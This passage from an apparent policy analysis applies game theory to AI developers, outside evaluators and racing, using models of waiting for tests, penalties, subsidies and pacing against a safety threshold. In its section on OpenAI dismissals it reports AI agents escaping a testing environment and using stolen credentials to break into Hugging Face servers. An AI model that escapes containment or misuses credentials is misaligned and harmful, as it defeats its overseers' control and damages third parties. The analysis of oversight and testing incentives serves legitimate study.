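| Penalty ends | 6 | 5 | Wait | Test thoroughly |

The penalty makes waiting the better choice for developers whatever evaluators do. Once developers wait, evaluators get 5 from thorough tests instead of 4. When the penalty ends, a developer that went back to releasing on schedule would drop from 6 to 5. The strict pair therefore outlasts the penalty that produced it, which fits the earlier definition of lock-in.

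If the government withdraws the penalty while evaluators are still testing lightly, developers will compare 1 with 3 and return to their old practice. The penalty has to last until more than two thirds of evaluators have switched.

A penalty of 1.5 is too small to change either side's behavior. Like the earlier fine of 1, it leaves developers facing light tests better off paying than waiting (1.5 against 1). But it reduces the developers' threshold share to one sixth. If just over a sixth of evaluators tested thoroughly for reasons of their own, as CAISI might for national security, a penalty of 1.5 would make developers wait, and the remaining evaluators would then test thoroughly too.

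The experiments offer mixed support for lock-in. Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort for some of their large groups, so nobody had a reason to choose less than 7. By the fifth round, 96% of people chose 7. Everyone choosing 7 was still an equilibrium when the researchers restored the cost, but within five rounds 84% of people chose the lowest effort. One person's doubt is enough to start such a collapse in a minimum game, whereas the strict pair in the base example can tolerate doubts among up to a third of each side.

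Brandts and Cooper had more success with their groups of four. They cut the bonus for ten groups from the largest size back to the original. By then, the lowest effort in eight of these groups was above zero. Four of the eight kept their level after the cut, two of them after a temporary dip, and the other four fell to a lower level. The model's nine developers fall between the group sizes in the two experiments, and the base example is more forgiving than either experiment.

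### How a shock could remove strict norms

A smaller push can move developers in the other direction, from the strict pair to the lax one, because a developer gains only 1 by waiting at the strict pair but gains 2 by releasing on schedule at the lax pair. Suppose a burst of competition for customers temporarily adds 1.5 to the payoff from releasing on schedule. Under thorough testing, developers now get 6.5 by releasing on schedule and 6 by waiting, so they stop waiting. Evaluators find that their thorough reports arrive too late and switch to light tests. The strict norm doesn't return when the competition eases, because a developer then gets 3 by releasing on schedule and only 1 by waiting.

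A shock to evaluators can do the same damage. If a funding cut makes each thorough test cost 1.5 more, evaluators get 3.5 from thorough tests and 4 from light ones, so they switch to light ones. Developers then stop waiting for reports, because the reports are no longer worth the wait. Restoring the money later won't bring back thorough testing, because evaluators get 0 from thorough tests and 2 from light ones when developers don't wait. A grant of slightly more than 0.5 per evaluator would have kept testing thorough despite the cut, whereas bringing it back takes more than 2 per evaluator even after the original funding is restored.

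A government that wants to protect a strict norm should therefore act during the shock. In the competition example, developers would have continued to wait if releasing on schedule had carried a temporary penalty of 1, because the payoff would have been 6 for waiting and 5.5 for releasing. Once both sides have switched, the same penalty has no effect.

### Changing one domain first, or both at once

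Whichever side leaves the lax pair first lowers its own payoff and raises the other side's. If developers move first, their payoff drops from 3 to 1 while evaluators' rises from 2 to 4. If evaluators move first, their payoff drops from 2 to 0 while developers' rises from 3 to 5. With these numbers, the total stays at 5 in either case and rises to 11 only when both sides have moved.

Subsidising evaluators may be easier than penalising developers. With a temporary grant of 2.5 for each thorough test, an evaluator gets 2.5 by testing thoroughly and 2 by not doing so, even if developers don't wait. Once evaluators test thoroughly, developers get 6 by waiting and 5 by not waiting, so they choose to wait and the grant can end. Developers' payoffs rise from 3 to 5 when evaluators switch, and to 6 when they switch too, so they have less reason to lobby against this change than against a penalty.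 But funding achieves little if developers deny evaluators access, so New York's $55 million research centre would need access as well as staff to have this effect.

Splitting the effort between the two domains can be a mistake. A penalty of 1.5 on developers and a grant of 1.5 to evaluators add up to more than a single push of 2.5, but the lax pair remains an equilibrium because each side would still lose 0.5 by moving alone. The two smaller pushes also reduce both threshold shares to one sixth, so a few early movers on either side could start the change. A government confident of finding those early movers, or of persuading everyone to move on the same date, can spread its effort. Otherwise, concentrating on one domain until it has moved is safer.

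The longer evaluators take to become thorough, the more developers lose during the transition. If developers begin waiting *L* months before evaluators become thorough, each loses 2 a month compared with the lax pair during that time, then gains 3 a month, recovering the loss after a further two thirds of *L*. If developers began waiting in January 2027 and testing became thorough only when Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028, they would break even around September 2028. A developer that expected the law to be delayed or repealed might reasonably refuse to start waiting.

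Kato (2020), in *Political Economic Transition and Output Loss*, models this problem for whole economies and calls the temporary loss a "valley of institutional change". Two complementary institutions each move from 0 (the old system) to 1 (the new one), at different speeds. If *S* and *R* are their positions, performance is

*αSR* − *β*(*S* − *R*)² + *γ*.

The first term is the benefit of the new system, the second is the cost of a mismatch, and *γ* is performance at the start. If one institution changes *r* times as fast as the other, performance falls at first whenever *α*/*β* is less than (*r* − 1)²/*r*. When both change at the same speed, this threshold is zero and performance does not fall. When company practice changes four times as fast as the law, the threshold is 2.25, so even a reform whose benefit is twice the cost of mismatch lowers performance before raising it. At that speed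 difference, with *α* and *β* both equal to 1, performance falls by about 0.31 before ending 1 above its starting level. The threshold is the same if the law is the faster of the two by the same factor.

Kato tested the idea on 57 Japanese industries between 1990 and 2005, when reforms weakened ties between government and industry faster than ties between banks and industry. Industries with a larger gap between the two sets of ties produced less, after allowing for capital and labour. But Kato treats the gap as a loss of complementarity, so the result supports the model only if the ties were complementary in the first place. Miwa and Ramseyer's doubts about the main bank apply here too.

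A legislature can narrow the gap in speed by leaving details to developers, as California's SB 53 does, so that it doesn't have to amend the law each time testing methods improve. But this also lets a developer weaken its framework as quickly as it could strengthen it.

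## Check whether developers compete within a domain or act in both

In the base example, a developer's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how evaluators test. But a developer can also lose customers when a rival releases first, and it can influence the evaluators and laws that the model treats as fixed. Both effects matter even if everyone chooses only once. A modeller can account for rivalry by adding terms to the payoff. Influence is harder to model because the developer then helps choose the rule it is supposed to respond to.

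### When a rival's release changes the payoff

Suppose there are two developers and evaluators test thoroughly. As before, waiting for the tests gives 6 and releasing on schedule gives 5. Releasing on schedule is called early release here, because what matters is reaching customers before the rival does. Let *d* be the extra gain from releasing early while the rival waits, and *c* the loss from waiting while the rival releases early. (In earlier sections *c* was a penalty.)

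| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 6 | 6 − *c* |
| Developer releases early | 5 + *d* | 5 |

A developer therefore gains 1 − *d* by waiting if its rival waits, and 1 − *c* if its rival releases early. Aoki's assumption amounts to setting both *d* and *c* to zero. Other values can lead to quite different outcomes, as these invented values do.

| Values | Gain from waiting if rival waits | Gain from waiting if rival releases early | Choices are | Outcome under thorough testing |
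|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.5, *c* = 2 | 0.5 | −1 | Complements | Both wait, or both release early |
| *d* = 2, *c* = 3 | −1 | −2 | Complements | Both release early |
| *d* = 2, *c* = 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Substitutes | One waits and the other releases early |

With *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 2, the developers are in a stag hunt. Each expects to do better by waiting only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to wait.

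With *d* = 2 and *c* = 3, a developer still loses less by waiting if its rival also waits, so the choices are complements. But releasing early is better for each developer whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both waited, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

With *d* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, the gain from being alone on the market is large and the loss from coming second is small. The early developer gets 7 and the one that waits gets 5.5. Each would rather be early, and the model can't predict which one will be.

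The choices are complements whenever *c* is greater than *d*. Mutual waiting and mutual early release are both stable only if *d* is also below 1 and *c* is above 1. If a modeller has shown only that *c* exceeds *d*, the game may still be a prisoner's dilemma.

A simple market doesn't produce two equilibria either. If early release only moves customers from one developer to the other, and those customers are worth the same to both, then *d* equals *c* and one choice is better whatever the rival does. There are two equilibria only if the developer left behind loses more than the early one gains, perhaps because some of its staff and investors leave for companies other than the rival.

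The modeller should also subtract from *d* any later loss that early release causes. In the race that AI models play in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company earns more in every round by developing unsafely, whatever the other company does. But each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company will lose everything it has earned. Someone who measured only the payoffs of a single round would see a prisoner's dilemma and miss this deterrent.

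### What happens to the strict and lax pairs

Evaluators prefer thorough testing only if more than two thirds of developers wait, so with two developers both must wait. Under light testing, a developer loses 2 by waiting even without rivalry, and rivalry adds to the loss. The lax pair is therefore an equilibrium in all three cases.

The strict pair is an equilibrium only when *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 2. When *d* = 2 and *c* = 3, developers release early no matter how thorough the tests are. When *d* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, only one of the two developers waits. That is too few for evaluators to keep testing thoroughly, so they switch to light testing, and the developer that was waiting then releases early too.

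Aoki's two conditions hold in every case. Thorough testing still raises a developer's gain from waiting by 3, whatever the rival does. A modeller could therefore confirm both conditions with excellent data and wrongly predict that a strict pair will last.

If evaluators have their own reasons to be thorough, as CAISI might, the split between one careful and one hasty developer can last even when their payoffs are identical. So the four developers without a full safety framework could have the same payoffs as the rest. Publishing a framework may be worth less once several rivals have done so.

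Rivalry also changes what a temporary penalty can do. A penalty of 2.5 was enough to move developers out of the lax pair when they ignored one another. With *c* = 2, a developer that expects its rival to keep releasing early loses 4 by waiting for light tests, so only a penalty above 4 is sure to work. Once both developers wait and testing is thorough, the government can remove the penalty, because a developer still gains 0.5 by waiting. With *d* = 2 and *c* = 3, the government would need a penalty above 5 at first, then a permanent one above 1 to keep developers from going back to early release.

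### What race models say about the size of *d*

Much depends on how valuable a small lead is. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who each choose how strong to make a risky technology. The most reckless choice alone determines the chance of a catastrophe that hits everyone. If there is no catastrophe, a player's chance of winning the prize is its technology's strength raised to the power *α*, divided by the sum of that quantity across all players. When *α* is large, a slight advantage in strength nearly decides the contest.

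Suppose two players can each choose strength 1, which is safe, or strength 2, which carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The prize is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of 1. If both choose strength 1, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5.

- If *α* = 0.5, a player that alone chooses 2 wins 59% of the time when there is no catastrophe. It expects 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 = 0.43, so it is better off staying safe.
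- If *α* = 2, it wins 80% of the time and expects 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62, so it takes the risk.

Both players choosing 2 is an equilibrium at either value, because a player that alone returned to 1 would be less likely to win without reducing the risk. A more decisive contest thus turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Polborn shows that maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium in the model, and the only one if *α* is high enough, even when the players value winning far less than they fear a catastrophe.

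Polborn also offers a different explanation of why developers' practices are alike. In any equilibrium where nobody randomises, all players choose the same level of caution, even if some care more about winning than others. This is because a player that is more careful than its most reckless rival can become stronger without adding to the risk. The explanation doesn't require a common template, a law or identical developers, but it does assume that the danger depends only on the most reckless developer. That may be true of a catastrophe that any one system could cause, but it isn't true of accidents that harm a developer's own users.

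*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model with a single solution, whereas Polborn's can have several. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity *e* measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

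Suppose nobody knows any team's capability and all teams have chosen the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The benefit *εse*/*µ* equals the cost *ε*/*n* when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

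If *µ* is at least *en*, teams choose full safety. When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.25 if there are four.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might arrive at this level by each cutting safety a little in response to the others. The formula gives only one level for given values of *µ*, *e* and *n*, even though this looks like a process with complements. History therefore has no lasting effect, and if enmity fell, safety would rise however long the teams had been careless. If this is the right model of AI development, a lax practice lasts only as long as its causes do, so lock-in is the wrong explanation.

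The same model complicates the case for thorough public testing. With two teams and the values above, the probability of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everyone knows every team's capability. In the second case, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the next team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the leading team takes little care in a close race. A detailed report on what an AI model can do may therefore raise customers' trust in it and show rivals how close they are.

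### More developers, more danger?

The most common claim about competition is that more of it makes developers less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports this claim with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

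They also find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, every firm races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Polborn's earlier model supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the benefit of being slightly more reckless is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This fraction falls from 0.25 for two players to about 0.1 for nine, because with many rivals a small advantage rarely changes who wins. If the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, two players are the worst case.

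Different assumptions about what developers give up for speed probably explain much of this disagreement. In the 2026 model, every dollar spent on speed is a dollar less for safety, and splitting up the industry makes firms spend more of their budgets on speed. The 2025 model has no budget to divide. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the benefit of cutting safety doesn't depend on the number of teams, but the expected harm to each team falls as teams are added, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

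Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition between developers speeds up AI development. In the paper's model, each developer commits a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. In an illustrative calibration, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

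The gap arises because developers compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the risk it creates. The share of the resulting difference in catastrophe risk attributed to competition depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it is 65% if full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe and 44% if it carries a 25% risk. However, Gan set the strength of competition so that racing developers would choose to use half their computing power for research, so competition's share partly reflects an assumption about how fast developers race.

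| Model | What determines the danger | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winning team's safety | More danger, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability |
| Polborn | The most reckless player | Less recklessness, if the prize is small compared with a catastrophe |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How firms divide resources between speed and safety | More speed and more danger |
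| Gan | Every developer's speed and safety research | Each developer has more reason to race, and total risk rises in the calibrated cases |

Gan also argues that September's White House accord won't slow the race, because its safety audits don't change what each developer gains from speed. In the example with *d* and *c*, better audits might raise the gain of 1 from waiting by making a report more valuable, but they wouldn't change *d* or *c*. An ideal form of open source would reduce both to zero, because every developer would publish its findings immediately and nobody could get ahead. But real releases come with delays, and developers keep some of their research private.

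It is better to work out *d* and *c* for the practice in question, because a modeller can't take the effect of market structure directly from this literature. For example, a developer may lose almost no sales by running a two-week test, but a six-month pause may make it lose its place in the market.

### Aoki's linked games

Institutional complementarity assumes that agents in one domain take the other domain's rule as given. This assumption also fails when the same player acts in both domains. In this case, which Aoki calls a linked game, the player makes "joint, consistent choices" in both domains, and Aoki treats the result as a single institution that spans them. Linking gives players more options, so it can sustain behaviour that would not last in either domain alone.

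Aoki's main example comes from Japanese villages in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. *“Individual” Social Capital, “Social” Networks, and Their Linkages to Economic Game* (Aoki 2011) describes how water ran downhill from one family's rice field to the next, so villagers couldn't cut off the water to a family that shirked its share of work on the canals. But families also depended on one another for help, company and festivals, and the village could exclude a serious shirker from all of these except help with funerals and fires.

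Suppose shirking saves a family work worth 3, and village life is worth 5 to it. If the village can't exclude shirkers, the family gains 3 by shirking. If the village can exclude them from village life, shirking would leave the family 2 worse off, so it does its share. Exclusion works because the same families are in both games and can use one to punish conduct in the other. Complementarity between two separate groups wouldn't produce this result.

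Linking can also restrain competition. Workers in a Chicago factory that the sociologist Michael Burawoy studied earned more for each extra piece. This could have started a race in which everyone worked harder and management cut the rates, but the workers limited their output to around 140% of the standard and shunned anyone who exceeded it.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, linking the two domains undid restraint. Bankers' contracts rewarded large gains and left clients with most of the rare, severe losses. Bankers also competed for prestige by designing high-yield products, which added to the risk-taking their contracts already encouraged. AI researchers, too, could most respect either the most careful company or the one with the most capable model.

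The base example allows both possibilities. If a developer can determine how thoroughly an evaluator tests, through the access or money it provides, it compares whole combinations of rules and picks the one it likes best.

- With the original payoffs, its best combination is waiting with thorough testing, which gives it 6. It would leave the lax pair on its own initiative, by granting enough access for a thorough test and waiting for the result.
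- In the earlier variant, where light testing adds 4 to its payoff, its best combination is early release with light testing, which gives it 7. It would then break up the strict pair, which was stable as long as it took thorough testing as given.

A developer's influence over evaluators can therefore preserve a norm or end it, depending on which pair the developer prefers. Aoki (2006) lists new ways of bundling games as one mechanism of institutional change. A developer that starts funding evaluators or making its staff available to them may change which rules can last, even if the cost of testing stays the same.

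Parties other than developers can also link games. Aoki describes venture capitalists in Silicon Valley who finance several start-ups to design the same component and then continue to fund only the best. Each start-up works harder than it would without rivals, which can make up for the cost of funding several. A large customer could likewise award a contract based on the quality of competing developers' safety evidence.

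### Developers' influence on the law

Developers also help to shape the laws they have to follow, both by lobbying and by setting an example with their own frameworks. Their motives are disputed. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) raises the possibility that such laws are a convenient way to control the market at a time when cheaper Chinese models are eroding American developers' commercial lead.

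The case with *d* = 2 and *c* = 3 shows why lobbying for a safety law is hard to interpret. Under thorough testing and without a law, both developers release early and each get 5. If a law fines any developer more than 2 for early release, both wait and each get 6. Even a purely selfish developer therefore has a reason to ask for a law that binds it too. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita making a similar argument, that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

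But the developer would do even better if the law bound only its rival, because the rival would wait while the developer released early and got 7. So support for regulation is consistent with both motives. Better evidence comes from the details of what a developer asks for, such as whether the law would exempt its own models or impose costs mainly on smaller competitors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

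A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was about contact between the company's staff and an outside evaluator. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

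Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers reject this account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also say they fear the dismissals have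 discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three disclosed. But on either account, what METR can learn depends partly on employees whom OpenAI can dismiss. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing rules that protect its secrets, and a developer that couldn't enforce such rules might give evaluators less information. If the researchers are right, their former colleagues may now tell METR less. METR's tests would then be less thorough even with the same staff and methods, and a modeller might wrongly record this as METR's choice.

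OpenAI's conduct also doesn't clearly fit either kind of linking. It invited METR in, which supports outside testing, then dismissed people whose work involved contact with METR, which may weaken outside testing. One could check this by comparing METR's access to OpenAI's models, documents and staff before and after October.

### When Aoki's assumption is close enough

Aoki's assumption doesn't have to be exactly true. If *d* and *c* are both below 1, waiting is still the better choice under thorough testing whatever rivals do, and early release is still better under light testing. The model therefore has the same two stable pairs as before, though the strict one is more fragile. With *d* and *c* both at 0.5, the share of evaluators that must test thoroughly for waiting to be the better choice rises from two thirds to five sixths. Rivalry is likely to be this weak when tests take days, when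 customers are tied to long contracts or when developers serve different markets.

The agents in the other domain must also be hard for a developer to influence. Thousands of small customers meet this condition fairly well, because a developer can't negotiate with each of them about the safety evidence they demand. The EU's AI Office comes closer to meeting it than METR or a hired auditor, because it has a legal right of access.

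A court that no developer can sway is another good case. The judge doesn't depend on the developer for access or money, so a developer deciding whether to release a model can reasonably take the court's standard of negligence as given. Taking it as given is less accurate if developers settle most claims before judgment, since they then influence which questions the court decides.

The assumption may also suit one decision and not another. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month has to take the current law as given, even if it is lobbying to change that law next year. A modeller can treat the law as a parameter when modelling the release, but needs a linked game to explain the lobbying.

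## Check what happens when developers watch and answer one another

So far, each developer has chosen only once. Real developers choose again with every new AI model, and they see at least some of what their rivals did last time. So a developer can't take its rivals' practice as given, because its choice today affects what they do next.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, with *d* = 2 and *c* = 3. Under thorough testing, each developer gets 6 if both wait, 5 if both release early and 7 if it alone releases early. Now suppose the two developers meet again with every new model. Each waits as long as the other has always waited, but releases early for ever once the other has done so. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. A developer that breaks ranks gets 7 once and 5 in every later round, instead of 6 throughout. If it values each round at a fraction *δ* of the round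 before, it does at least as well by waiting when

6 ≥ 7(1 − *δ*) + 5*δ*,

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. Sufficiently patient developers will therefore keep waiting, even though the payoffs in each round are still those of a prisoner's dilemma. Releasing early in every round remains an equilibrium too, so repetition has added a second outcome that can last.

Evaluators can strengthen the threat by switching to light testing once developers stop waiting. The developer that stopped waiting first then gets 3 in later rounds instead of 5, and *δ* ≥ 1/4 is enough to keep both waiting.

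### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, apply this reasoning to the speed of AI development. Two developers each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A developer's capability, *A*, is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two developers' capabilities.

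A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions' readiness, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both developers face a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already. The hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. During a pause, existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

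A disaster ends both developers' profits for good, and this is the only harm from it that they count. Until then, developer *i*, whose rival is *j*, earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ).

Here *α* measures how strongly a developer's own progress raises its profit, and *β* how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and both developers discount future profit at rate *r*.

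The analysis focuses on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both developers always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, developers that are both at the threshold advance with it at speed *g*. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader responds in whatever way is most profitable, which may mean slowing down until the other catches up. If the two are level but above the threshold, they pause when they are close to it and race when they are far above it, because a long pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them in danger for too long.

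### Where racing and pacing can last

In this model, an equilibrium has to hold from every starting position. Whether a strategy profile is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Equilibrium | Can't last from a tie at the threshold |
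| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. If both developers slow from speed 1 to speed *g*, each one's profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but they avoid the hazard. When the hazard is smaller than the lost growth, racing together is worth more. A rival then can't deter a developer from racing, because the developer that races sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does.

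The upper cutoff is for a leader whose rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to speed *g*, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, and its rival's progress still hurts it as much as before. When the hazard is above the cutoff, even this leader gains by slowing for a while, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium.

The two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)*β* apart, so they would coincide if *β* were zero. Racing and pacing can therefore both last only because a rival's progress reduces a developer's profit.

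Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient developers all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises linearly with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as developers can. Pacing also depends on where developers start. If safety is already far behind, the leader races for ever even under the pacing profile.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. In that model, a greater shared catastrophe doesn't restrain the race, because it harms the developer that deploys first and the one that waits equally, and so cancels out of the decision. The second to deploy also gets almost nothing if the first succeeds. The two models disagree mainly about whether holding back makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because the danger depends on how far ahead the leader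 is, and the leader can stop. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way.

### Why slowing down alone loses money

Fudenberg and Koh's main example has *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 1/2 and *r* = 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. They chose a hazard that rises with distance and gives an effective hazard of 0.9. This is between the cutoffs, so both profiles are equilibria.

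Payoffs are multiples of each developer's initial rate of profit. If both developers pace from the threshold, profit grows at 0.5 and there is no hazard, so each expects 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, profit grows at 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so each expects 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448. Each developer would therefore prefer that both pace rather than both race.

Suppose one developer is at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival is behind at 0.1. If the leader slows to speed 1/2 while the rival continues at full speed, the gap closes at a speed of 1/2, so the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. During that time, the leader's profit doesn't grow, because the gain from its own progress (2 × 1/2) equals the loss from its rival's progress (1 × 1).

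- The leader earns (1 − *e*^−0.6)/3 = 0.1504 while the rival catches up.
- Everything after that is worth only *e*^−0.6 = 0.5488 as much, because of discounting.
- If both then race, the leader expects 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396 in total.

Racing from the start would have given the leader 0.3448, so slowing down loses it about 1.5%. The leader was safe for a short time, but it gave up its lead and ended up in the same race.

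If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, the leader's total is 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699, about 7% more than from racing. The leader acts the same way in both cases until the rival draws level. Whether slowing down is worthwhile for the leader depends on what it expects the rival to do next, so a modeller who records only the slowdown and the immediate loss can't tell whether slowing down was a mistake.

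### How long progress can stay hidden

A developer can respond only to the moves by rivals that it can see. Developers use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the capability, and it produces neither profit nor danger.

Suppose both developers have promised to pace, and each will race as soon as it sees that the other has raced. A developer that secretly races for *L* units of time before its rival finds out gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps if both then race.

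The effect is easiest to calculate if the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged. Secret racing is then worth 0.4167 − 0.0718*e*^(−2.4*L*), while pacing is still worth 0.4.

| Lag (*L*) | Payoff from secret racing | Payoff from pacing | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 | Yes |
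| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 | No |

The longest lag at which pacing can last is about 0.61 in the example's units of time. These units don't correspond to months, because the example's discount rate and growth rates are not estimates. To find the limit in months, a modeller would need to estimate the hazard, the discount rate and the profit from a lead.

The lag has a limit only when the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can last at any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper one. Racing is an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model. This version uses a weaker test of equilibrium than the earlier one because it doesn't require that developers would still want to follow their plans after an unexpected move.

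Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. A thorough report is valuable here because a rival reads it and decides not to race, whereas in the base example it is valuable because customers trust it.

### Are racing and pacing institutional complements?

In Aoki's model, a developer takes the rule in the other domain as fixed. Applying the same test to rivals means asking what a developer would do if its rival's speed stayed fixed whatever the developer did. The payoffs below are for the constant hazard of 0.9, with both developers starting level at the threshold.

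| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Developer races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

Racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing loses the developer 0.088 if its rival races but only 0.017 if its rival paces, so the two developers' choices are complements. Since pacing is a loss either way, it lasts in the middle range only because racing would provoke the rival to race. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is the better reply even to a rival that would never retaliate.

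Racing and pacing in the middle range are therefore not institutional complements. Both depend on how each developer responds to the other's choices, and both lie within a single domain, since the two developers compete in the same market and choose among the same speeds. A modeller who called them complements because there are two equilibria would misidentify the cause.

The two explanations predict different reactions to the same events. The table assumes that the practice in question is waiting for outside testing.

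| What happens | If waiting rests on rivals' responses | If waiting rests on thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| One developer stops waiting, but evaluators stay thorough | Rivals stop waiting too | Rivals continue to wait |
| Evaluators switch to light testing, but no developer has moved yet | Developers may continue to wait | Developers stop waiting |
| Developers can no longer see one another's practice | Waiting becomes less common | Waiting continues while testing stays thorough |
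| Developers expect competition between them to end soon | Waiting becomes less common | Waiting continues while testing stays thorough |

The event in the top row is weak evidence alone, because a rival may stop waiting when it is losing customers now rather than to carry out a threat. A loss of visibility is more informative because it removes the ability to respond without changing the immediate payoffs. Both explanations can also be true, as in the opening example, where evaluators' switch to light testing halved the patience that developers needed.

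### When one developer slows and its rivals adjust

Gan asks a related question, but the three developers in Gan's model can't respond to one another over time. Each chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. As the last section reported, the modeled period lasts 18 months if developers race and 69 months under a common rule. The rule also reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

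A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, partly because no developer's chance of winning the commercial prize changes when they all slow together.

Gan then lets one developer slow down alone. Its two rivals, which start at a research share of 50%, choose new shares in reply.

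| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe if one is restrained | Risk if all three adopt the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Restraint by one developer achieves 27% to 30% of what the same restraint by all three would achieve. Even if one developer almost stops its research, its rivals respond by slowing only from 50% to 35%.

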